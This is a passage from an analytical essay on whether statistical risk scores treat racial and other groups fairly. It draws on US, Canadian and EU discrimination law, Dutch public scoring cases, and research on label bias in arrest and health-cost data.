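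In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), the legal scholar Crystal Yang and the economist Will Dobbie propose using race to build a model and then making each person's score independent of race. They point out that a race-blind model can give extra weight to facts such as a person's neighbourhood because those facts stand in for race. Suppose that living in a certain district adds 10 percentage points to anyone's risk and that being black is associated with another 20. Suppose also that black and white people are equally numerous, and that 80% of black people and 20% of white people live in the district.

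| | Risk if black | Risk if white | Race-blind score | Score with the proxy effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the district | 50% | 30% | 46% | 40% |
| Lives elsewhere | 40% | 20% | 24% | 30% |

The race-blind model raises residents' scores by 22 points, of which 10 come from the district itself and 12 from the proxy effect. Yang and Dobbie propose including race when estimating the weights, which isolates the 10 points, and then scoring everyone using the average value for race. Neighbours with the same record then get the same score whatever their race. Using pretrial data from New York City, they found that almost all commonly used models had substantial proxy effects, and that removing these effects would reduce the number of black defendants detained.

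The method fits the comparison in *Manhart* better than tracks do, but it reduces accuracy. In the example, black people's average risk is 48% and their average score falls from 41.6% to 38%, while white people's average risk is 22% and their average score rises from 28.4% to 32%. A defender who wants the most accurate estimates would object to both changes, because they move the average scores further from the average risks. It is also uncertain whether a court would accept the method, since a developer has to use race to build the model and does so partly to change who is detained.

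### The federal retreat since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, review pending ones and repeal the relevant Title VI rules. It also directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so this one mainly affected what agencies do.

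On 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed the ban on methods that have the effect of discriminating by race from its Title VI rules. The ban had applied since 1966 to recipients of the department's funding, including police forces and state courts. The department argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that the ban pushed recipients to consider race to avoid liability. The Supreme Court had cast doubt on such rules in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) and held that private individuals could not sue to enforce them. Only the government could enforce them, and now that the ban is gone, a defendant who believes that a court's risk score has an unjustified racial effect can no longer turn to the department under these rules.

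The Department of Transportation (2026) followed by removing disparate impact from its Title VI rules on 11 June 2026, and the Education Department did so in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services made the same change in a final rule (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026), which matters for hospitals that use scores to allocate care. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

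Title VII is harder to change because Congress put disparate impact into the statute. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its guidelines were unconstitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia had predicted in *Ricci* that "the war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later. The office's solution is to keep the doctrine only as a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination, by changing what each side has to prove:

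- The worker has to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and has to allege facts supporting this from the start of the case.
- The employer only has to show that the practice is a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and criminal background checks count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.
- The worker also has to identify an alternative that is equally effective and causes less disparity.

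On this reading, almost any risk score with some predictive power would survive a disparate impact claim. An employer who copied the redlining bank's method might still lose, because a better alternative was available and refusing it suggests a hidden motive. Disparate impact law would therefore hardly conflict with the formal equality defence.

The office's reading is difficult to reconcile with the 1991 statute, under which an employer who cannot justify a practice loses at the second step, whether or not the worker can offer an alternative. The office requires an alternative in every case. Its reading is also difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court ruled against the company despite findings that it had not intended to discriminate. Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a reply, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*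 (2026), that the office misdescribes the burden of proof and has no evidence for the claim that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They add that the office's opinions do not bind anyone outside the executive branch.

Still, the Supreme Court could accept the office's approach. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it read a section of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only where there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination, although Congress had amended that section to cover discriminatory results. The office relies heavily on this ruling, but the case concerned electoral maps, and the Court has not yet decided whether the same reasoning applies to employment.

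Federal agencies are acting on the opinion in the meantime. The US Office of Personnel Management has removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring. On 28 October 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records. It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the proposal takes effect, the four-fifths rule will no longer be part of federal regulations, though a worker could still prove a disparity in court with other statistics.

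Workers can also still sue. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion did not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. In one private case about automated screening, a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for job applicants aged 40 and over to proceed together against the software company Workday. They allege that its tools disproportionately reject older people. Their claim rests on the federal age discrimination statute, which the June opinion did not address.

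State laws differ on whether an AI system's unequal effects can make its use unlawful. An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or from using zip codes as a proxy for one. A Texas law that took effect the same day forbids developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate, and provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. An employer that uses the same score in both states could therefore have to justify the score's unequal effects under the Illinois law but not under the Texas law.

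## Discrimination law in Canada and Europe

In Canada and the European Union, a practice can be unlawful discrimination because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. Canadian law explicitly aims at substantive equality, the principle that treatment should be judged by how it affects groups' actual position, including their existing disadvantage. Many scholars read EU law the same way. Both systems therefore seem at odds with the formal equality defence, but most of the risk scores that have failed legal challenges there failed because nobody had shown they were accurate, which defenders also accept as a requirement.

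### The "similarly situated" test

Mark Andrews, a British citizen living permanently in British Columbia, met every requirement for practising law there except Canadian citizenship. He challenged that requirement under section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which guarantees everyone equal protection and benefit of the law without discrimination. In section 15 cases, lower courts had been asking whether a law treated people differently even though they were "similarly situated" in relation to its purpose.

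In *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Andrews and abandoned that test. Justice William McIntyre, whose account of equality the other judges accepted, called the test "seriously deficient" and said that, taken literally, it could justify the Nuremberg Laws of Nazi Germany, which treated all Jews alike. He added that identical treatment "may frequently produce serious inequality". In the 1970s, similar reasoning had led the Court to uphold unemployment insurance rules that disadvantaged pregnant women, on the ground that they treated all pregnant women alike. According to *Andrews v Law Society of British Columbia*, an account by LEAF, a women's legal organisation that intervened in the case, the Court also recognised that discrimination could be unintentional.

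McIntyre's objection resembles Hart's complaint that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is an empty form. If legislators can decide which likeness matters, almost any law satisfies it. Canadian courts now use a two-step test, which the Federal Court of Appeal (2025) restated in a case about prison risk scores. A claimant must show that a law or official practice creates a distinction based on a protected trait, "on its face or in its impact", and that it imposes a burden that reinforces, perpetuates or worsens the group's disadvantage. The law or practice need only contribute to the unequal impact, and the claimant does not have to prove a discriminatory purpose, which the US Constitution requires. The government can still try to justify the law or practice.

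After *Andrews*, a prison service can't defeat a discrimination claim just by saying that it treats people with equal scores alike. But the legal test for discrimination doesn't require equal error rates. A claimant who proved that a tool had a higher false positive rate for Indigenous prisoners would still have to show that the tool contributed to the disparity and made an existing disadvantage worse.

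### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had spent more than 30 years in federal prison for murder and attempted murder. From 2000 he complained that the Correctional Service of Canada was assessing him with tools that nobody had validated for Indigenous people. He eventually challenged five in court:

- the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which assesses psychopathy but which staff also used to assess the risk of reoffending;
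- the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, which assess the risk of violent reoffending;
- the Static-99, which estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending;
- the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender, which assesses the risk of sexual reoffending and helps staff to plan treatment.

Their developers had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous populations. Ewert's scores had influenced decisions about his security level, parole recommendations and requests for escorted absences. His expert witness, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound.

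In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled by seven votes to two that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about offenders was as accurate as possible. The government argued that this duty covered only record-keeping, and that a risk score could predict more or less well but could not be accurate or inaccurate. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, replied that in that case the service had to rely on scores that predicted strongly. The government had also praised the tools as more objective than clinical judgement, but Wagner saw this as a further reason to check them, since their usefulness depended on scientific validation.

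Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong. It was enough that the service had known of credible doubts since 2000 and had not done the research, though it could have. It had studied other tools for the same problem and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. If it wanted to keep these five, it had to find out whether they worked differently for Indigenous people, and might then have to change how it used them or stop using them. The two dissenting judges shared the majority's concern about the service's inaction but thought the statute required only accurate records of the scores.

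All nine judges rejected the constitutional claims. Ewert could show that using the tools was arbitrary only with evidence that they had no rational connection to predicting risk, and Hart's testimony fell well short of that. The equality claim failed because nobody had shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The lack of research had helped Ewert's claim under the statute, but it hurt his Charter claims because such research was the most likely source of the proof he needed.

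*Ewert* requires the prison service to take reasonable steps to find out whether its scores are equally accurate, and to respond to what it learns. It does not require equal accuracy, though people sometimes describe it that way. The only remedy was a declaration that the service had breached its duty. The Court did not overturn any decision about Ewert or restore the trial judge's order against using the tools on him.

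Wagner wrote that prison officials must stop assuming that identical treatment is fair to every offender. A defender of formal equality could accept everything the Court required, even though Wagner's wording seems to reject that view. If a tool overstates the risk of Indigenous offenders, applying it to everyone treats equal risks unequally. A thoroughly validated tool that still sent more Indigenous people to maximum security would be a harder case. The Court read the prison statute as directing officials to advance substantive equality in "correctional outcomes", which might count against such a tool, but it did not have to decide that question.

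### The Canadian tools since Ewert

Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* has since examined the Static-99R, a revised version of one of the five tools. The study covered 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes, all of whom officials had classified as having a high level of risk or need. The researchers found no evidence of cultural bias in the Static-99R, because Indigenous men reoffended about as often as its published norms predicted. They advised against using a related tool, the Static-2002R, which overestimated Indigenous men's risk, although the ten-year test included only 101 Indigenous men.

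The favourable result for the Static-99R concerns calibration, but the tool was less good at ranking Indigenous men by risk than white men. Over ten years, a randomly chosen recidivist scored higher than a randomly chosen non-recidivist 66% of the time among Indigenous men and 72% among white men. The favourable result may also not hold for men whom officials had not already singled out as high-risk.

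Much of the later dispute concerns a tool that Ewert did not challenge, the Custody Rating Scale, which recommends a security level for each new federal prisoner. The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) found that the prison service had last validated the scale in 2012 and had never validated it for Black prisoners. Its developers had used a sample of men more than 30 years earlier. The audit gives these initial placements for April 2018 to December 2021:

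| | Minimum | Medium | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Indigenous men | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Black men | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| White women | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Indigenous women | 26% | 66% | 8% |

These gaps do not show that the scale overstates anyone's risk, and staff decisions also contributed to them. Staff overrode the scale's recommendation in 30% of assessments. When it recommended minimum security, they chose a higher level for 53% of Indigenous women, compared with 27% of other women, and for 46% of Indigenous men, compared with 33% of other men. Neither better validation nor replacing the scale with staff judgment would reduce the part of the disparity that comes from these overrides.

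The prison service published new studies of the scale in 2023. One of them, *Revalidation of the custody rating scale for Indigenous men offenders* (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, 2023), examined 5,967 men starting a sentence and 2,023 returning after their release was revoked. Men with a higher recommended security level were more likely to be involved in incidents or disciplinary charges, though the link was weaker among those returning. This is evidence that the scale can rank Indigenous men by risk. To learn whether it treats them like other prisoners of equal risk, researchers would have to compare incident rates for Indigenous and other prisoners at the same recommended level.

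In 2019, Parliament went beyond accuracy by amending the prison statute. Officials must now consider the systemic and background factors that affect Indigenous people, but may use them in assessing risk only if they "could decrease the level of risk". Even if a history of family separation strongly predicted misconduct, officials could not use it as a background factor of this kind to raise a prisoner's estimated risk. This restriction is hard to reconcile with making the score as accurate as possible.

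Aileen Michel, an Indigenous woman who has been in federal prison, argues that the Custody Rating Scale and related tools put Indigenous women at a disadvantage. The scale counts employment, education, family relationships and housing, so in her view the damage that colonisation did to Indigenous people's lives raises their scores. She wants to sue on behalf of Indigenous women as a group. A lower court refused to allow this, partly because wardens decide each case individually, and at times officials had given Michel a lower security level than the scale recommended.

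In March 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal agreed that Michel's written claim lacked the necessary facts but gave her another chance. It reasoned that a practice can discriminate against a group without harming every member, and that a court could decide for all the women at once whether the tools discriminate "in the aggregate". It did not decide whether they do. If Michel can prove that the tools overstate Indigenous women's risk, she will have the evidence that Ewert lacked.

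### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

Direct discrimination in EU law means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected trait, such as sex or ethnic origin. For most traits, only narrow exceptions can excuse it. Indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact in the United States, occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant has shown the disadvantage, the organisation using the rule has to justify the rule.

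Different thresholds for men and women would normally raise a question of direct discrimination, while a single threshold that burdens one ethnic group more would raise one of indirect discrimination. In the second case, the score's accuracy would be part of the justification. Accuracy alone might not be enough, because an organisation also has to show that it could not reasonably achieve its aim in a less harmful way. The main EU equality directives cover employment and, for some traits, services such as housing, education and insurance, but they mostly do not cover criminal sentencing.

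The clearest conflict with the formal equality defence came in insurance. A 2004 EU directive required insurers to stop charging men and women differently but let member states keep an exemption. The exemption applied where sex was a determining factor in the risk according to "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data", as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* summarises it. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the exemption. In *Case C-236/09* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held it invalid because it had no time limit. From 21 December 2012, insurers had to charge new male and female customers the same prices.

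Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of male and female drivers, who cost it an average of €600 and €400 a year respectively. Charging each sex its average cost would treat equal risks equally, as far as the insurer can estimate risk from sex. At a common price of €500, women would pay €100 more than their average cost and men €100 less. Like the US Supreme Court in *Manhart*, a pensions case, the Court required a common price without disputing the statistics. Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, calls the Court's ruling a sharp turn away from the view that insurers may use almost any criterion that actuarial science supports.

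EU governments had argued that men and women were not in comparable situations because their risks differed. The Court answered that the directive itself treated them as comparable. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Court accepted a gradual introduction of equal pricing, with transitional periods. It rejected an exemption that could postpone the directive's goal indefinitely. This reasoning is narrow and does not establish that every accurate prediction based on sex is unlawful.

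Kokott (2010), in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*, had offered the Court the broader argument that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for factors that affect risk more directly, such as people's work and habits. That argument supports collecting better information, which defenders also favour, but it does not explain what an insurer should do if sex still predicts risk after the insurer has considered all other factors. European Commission guidance allows insurers to keep using real risk factors that are associated with sex. For example, they may charge more for cars with large engines, even if men drive more of them.

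### Fairness measures that preserve existing differences

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) that many popular measures of fairness fit EU law poorly. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly reproduces the recorded outcomes always satisfies it. In the worked example, a perfect prediction would label 44% of group A and 32% of group B high risk. It would be calibrated and, because it made no errors, would also satisfy error-rate balance. If the difference between the groups came from past discrimination, the prediction would reproduce that difference and still satisfy both measures. The argument therefore counts against ProPublica's standard as much as Northpointe's.

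Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell believe that EU law aims to change unequal conditions, not just to avoid adding to them. They recommend "bias transforming" measures, which even a perfectly accurate prediction can fail. The simplest requires equal selection rates for each group. They favour a version that compares groups after allowing for factors a court would accept as legitimate. They claim that using a bias-preserving measure can produce a disadvantage that the user then has to justify, but not that it is automatically illegal.

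Under that concession, a lender with good evidence that its score predicts default could argue that a single threshold is an appropriate and necessary way to avoid bad loans. Their preferred measure can reveal a disparity, but the result depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate, and someone still has to decide that. The label in the worked example passes if estimated risk is one of those factors, because everyone with the same risk gets the same label, and fails otherwise.

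EU law also limits what an organisation may do to remove a disparity. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions in favour of individual men. An agency that automatically applied a more lenient threshold to one ethnic group would be closer to the rule in *Kalanke*. A difference in outcomes is also not always a bias that needs correcting. A hospital that found more diabetes in one group would not help anyone by screening both groups at the same rate.

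### Public risk scoring in the Netherlands

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. For about a decade, the education agency DUO used a risk score to help choose which of them to investigate for fraud. Vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents received higher scores. The formula did not use ethnic origin, but students with a migration background were more likely to be checked. The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. That November, the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the scoring was discriminatory and unlawful because DUO had no adequate justification for its criteria. The same month, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students.

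DUO applied the same formula to everyone, but equal scores justify equal suspicion only if they reflect the risk of fraud. DUO did not justify its criteria, which would also trouble a defender of equal treatment. The difference in how often groups were checked was enough to require an explanation.

Amsterdam tried to even out the error rates of a model that selected welfare applications for investigation before putting it into regular use, as Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in June 2025. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Developers reweighted the training data, which balanced the error rates on past records. In a live trial with new applicants, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

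### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies many risk-scoring systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits, lenders use to judge creditworthiness, and police use to assess the risk of reoffending. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and documentation, examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and ensure appropriate accuracy and human oversight. Public bodies must assess the likely effect on fundamental rights before using one. The Act does not specify whether to prioritise calibration or error-rate balance, so a provider that examines its data carefully may still have to decide which disparities count as bias.

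The Act also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses described here. Under that timetable, an agency using a high-risk score in December 2026 would not yet have to meet these duties, but the older rules against direct and indirect discrimination would already apply.

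## When the records misstate what people did

Courts detain people before trial to prevent crime, but most of the scores they can use estimate the chance of a new arrest. Police never hear of many crimes, make no arrest for many others, and sometimes arrest the wrong person. Under the formal equality defence, people are alike when they pose the same risk of the harm that justifies the decision. Two people with the same risk of arrest may have different risks of committing a crime, and a court that treats them identically would then violate the defence's own standard.

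A score's target variable is also called its "label", which is different from the high-risk label that an official sees. Label bias is a systematic gap between the target variable and the outcome that matters. It creates unfairness between groups when the gap is larger in one group than in another. But if police arrested half of all offenders in every group, arrest scores would be half as high as the true risks, and people with equal scores would still have equal risks.

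### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose that groups C and D have 1,000 people each and behave identically. In each group, 300 people commit an offence. Police arrest 60% of the offenders in C but only 40% of those in D, and arrest nobody else. The arrest rates are therefore 18% in C and 12% in D. A perfectly accurate arrest score equals each person's risk of offending multiplied by the share of offenders whom police arrest in that person's group:

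| Risk of offending | People in each group | Arrest score in C | Arrest score in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 250 | 12% | 8% |
| 30% | 500 | 18% | 12% |
| 40% | 250 | 24% | 16% |

Dividing the score by the share of offenders arrested gives the risk of offending. A score of 12% therefore means a risk of 12/60, or 20%, in C and 12/40, or 30%, in D.

If a court labels everyone with a score of at least 15% as high-risk, it labels 750 people in C and 250 in D. Someone with a 30% risk of offending gets the label in C but not in D. The false positive rate, measured by arrests, is 73% in C and 24% in D. Here the groups' risks are the same and the whole gap comes from policing, although a defender would normally attribute such a gap to a difference in risk.

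### Why the usual tests miss the problem

The arrest score in the example is calibrated. Police arrest 30 of the 250 people in C with a score of 12%, and 60 of the 500 people in D with the same score. An auditor who had only scores and arrests could not distinguish this case from a second one, in which police are equally effective in both groups but people in C offend more:

| | First case, C / D | Second case, C / D |
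|---|---|---|
| Share of people who offend | 30% / 30% | 45% / 30% |
| Share of offenders arrested | 60% / 40% | 40% / 40% |
| Share of people arrested | 18% / 12% | 18% / 12% |
| Risk of offending at a score of 12% | 20% / 30% | 30% / 30% |

In the second case, people with equal scores really do pose equal risks. But both cases have the same number of arrests at every score, so every test based on those numbers, including tests of calibration, error rates and overall accuracy, gives the same result in both. To tell the cases apart, the auditor needs evidence about offending that does not come from arrests, because more arrest data would not help.

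Critics who want equal error rates face the same difficulty. If the court raises C's threshold to 20%, it labels 250 people in each group, and the false positive rates are almost equal, at 23% and 24%. In the first case, this is a correction, because the label now goes to everyone with a 40% risk of offending and nobody else. In the second case, people in C with a 45% risk avoid the label while people in D with a 40% risk receive it.

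Label bias also undermines the advice to use every available fact. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If 60% of offences there lead to an arrest, compared with 40% elsewhere, three past arrests suggest about five offences there and seven or eight elsewhere. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less and, if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, is less likely to offend again. But a model trained on arrests will tend to raise that person's score, because police there make more arrests. Adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

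Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under a condition on the form of the model, developers should leave out a fact if, among people whose records are otherwise the same, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or with fewer arrests but more offending. If the errors in the records are random and unrelated to the recorded facts, extra information still helps. They illustrate the result with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, simulating the offending because nobody had recorded it. Whether leaving out location improves the predictions depends on the relationship they assume between location and crime.

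Race can have the same effect as the neighbourhood. In Mayson's New Orleans example, taking race into account should lower a black man's estimated risk, but a model trained on the city's arrests might raise it, because police arrested black men so often. The strongest form of the defence, which allows race to inform the estimate, therefore depends on training the model to predict the right outcome.

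### A health score that predicted costs

Hospitals often have the outside evidence that courts lack. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the developer had trained the model to predict medical costs, without using race as an input. The researchers obtained scores, bills, diagnoses and test results for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

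The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, black patients cost an average of $35,541 over the following year and white patients $34,059. But black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

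Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care even with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination may also reduce the care black patients receive.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure overstates what a new model could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year that the score was supposed to predict. The researchers also trained three models on the same hospital's data, each with a different target variable,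 and examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it had learned to predict, and changing the target nearly doubled the black share of the top group. Even the last model may understate black patients' needs, since people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses.

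### Arrests compared with offending

Researchers cannot measure offending directly, so they compare arrests with what people say they have done, what victims report, or what police record about each crime. For drugs, these comparisons suggest that arrests overstate black people's offending relative to white people's. Mayson cites an American Civil Liberties Union report that black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate but that police arrest black people for it much more often. She also cites a study of young people in three cities that found large racial differences in police contact after allowing for self-reported offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe research in Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did.

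Self-reports are also imperfect, because people may conceal what they have done. Even if two groups have equal shares of drug users, one may be more exposed to arrest because its members use drugs more often or in more public places. These surveys are good evidence that arrests are a distorted measure of drug use, but a developer cannot derive an exact correction from them.

For violence, the distortion can run the other way. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, and police had recorded both as black or white. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest:

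| | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

On these figures, arrests would understate black people's violent offending relative to white people's. Much of the gap reflects where crimes happen. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. Within each place, the rates were similar for black and white offenders, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. If each offender committed one assault, a calibrated arrest score of 12% would mean a 46% risk of committing assault in Memphis and 22% in the Nashville area, so two people of the same race could have the same score and very different risks.

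Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The researchers cannot tell from the data which is right, and police forces may also record crimes differently. The study covers only crimes known to the police, and a national survey suggests that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. After adjusting for the circumstances of each crime, the researchers found a small association between race and arrest for assaults, but its size and direction varied with the cases they included. They therefore warn against relying on a single estimate of the effect of race.

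A score for "any arrest" combines offences for which arrest records may be distorted in opposite directions, so general facts about policing cannot establish the direction of the overall distortion. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is biased because social biases distort the relationship between offending and arrest. That is plausible, but ProPublica's data contain no measure of offending apart from arrests, so they cannot show how large the bias is or which group it favours. PATTERN's calibration figures have the same limitation, because they compare prisoners' points with later arrests and returns to custody.

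### Arrests for serious violence

Defenders can reply that records of arrests for violence are much more reliable than arrest records in general. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) tested a tool that federal probation officers use to plan supervision after release. Their sample was 33,074 black and white people matched by age, sex and type of offence. They relied mainly on arrests for violence, which they called "the most unbiased criterion available", because police have less discretion over violent crimes than over drug or public-order offences.

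They gave three further reasons for trusting arrest records, particularly for violence. Victims' descriptions of their attackers show about the same racial differences as arrests do, and so do self-reports of serious offending. A person's likelihood of arrest also changes as their risk factors change, which suggests that arrests track behaviour.

The last reason shows that arrests are informative about offending, but not that they are equally informative for each group. The first two are stronger, but they concern averages, which can match even if the chance of arrest varies greatly from place to place. Averages can also match because errors cancel out. Fogliato and colleagues note that crimes against black victims are generally more likely to reach the police, which could offset the lower chance that police then make an arrest.

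Skeem and Lowenkamp's results illustrate why a calibration test cannot show which records to trust. Black and white people with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested for any offence, but black people were slightly more likely to be rearrested for violence. The tool was therefore closer to calibrated on arrests of any kind, the records that Skeem and Lowenkamp trusted less.

Developers also have less data to learn from when they predict violence. In one sample, 27% of people had a new arrest, but only 7% had one for violence. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes this as a trade-off between how meaningful the data are and how plentiful they are. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded that it could not predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. Mayson praises this decision and argues that an agency that cannot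 predict violence well enough should not predict a more common event instead.

Even a score for violent arrest combines very different crimes. Police make an arrest in about half of aggravated assaults but only about a quarter of rapes. Fogliato and colleagues point out that such a score may therefore understate the risk posed by sex offenders. Arrests for serious violence are probably a better target than arrests for any offence, particularly where drug enforcement is uneven, but anyone defending a score that predicts them still needs local evidence that they reflect offending equally well across groups.

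### Choosing a better target

The developer of the health score repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They did not need separate thresholds or any adjustment for race. Hospitals could still give places to the patients with the highest scores, in keeping with the defence, and those scores would be a better guide to who needed help.

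This is the defenders' best reply, but courts cannot easily copy it. Convictions usually depend on arrests, and victim surveys do not name offenders. Fogliato and colleagues note that self-reports come mainly from young people in particular areas.

If a developer knew what share of offenders police arrested in each group, they could correct the scores by dividing by that share. But Mayson observes that the scale of the distortion is rarely known, and a wrong guess could make it worse. For example, a developer might lower black defendants' scores for violence to allow for over-policing. If the pattern Fogliato and colleagues found also held for those defendants, their scores would already be too low relative to white defendants', and lowering them further would increase the error.

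### Human judges and the same records

Mayson also argues that abandoning scores would not solve the problem. A judge without a score still looks at past arrests and convictions to predict much the same events, and may add personal prejudice. She cites a 2016 review that found structured risk assessments more accurate than unstructured ones. But comparisons that use rearrests as the outcome rely on the same kind of flawed records as the scores. A judge who rightly discounted arrests from an over-policed neighbourhood could appear less accurate than a tool that did not.

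Human review corrected little, if any, of the bias in the health study. Doctors received information about patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. The doctors had seen the scores, so the study does not show what they would have done without seeing them.

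Mayson is right that replacing a score with a judge may make the same distortion harder to see. But this argument is only about which method is worse. A score that treats unlike people alike is no fairer just because a judge would make the same mistake. The argument also leaves out the option of basing fewer decisions on predictions.

### Whether a distorted measure can justify detention

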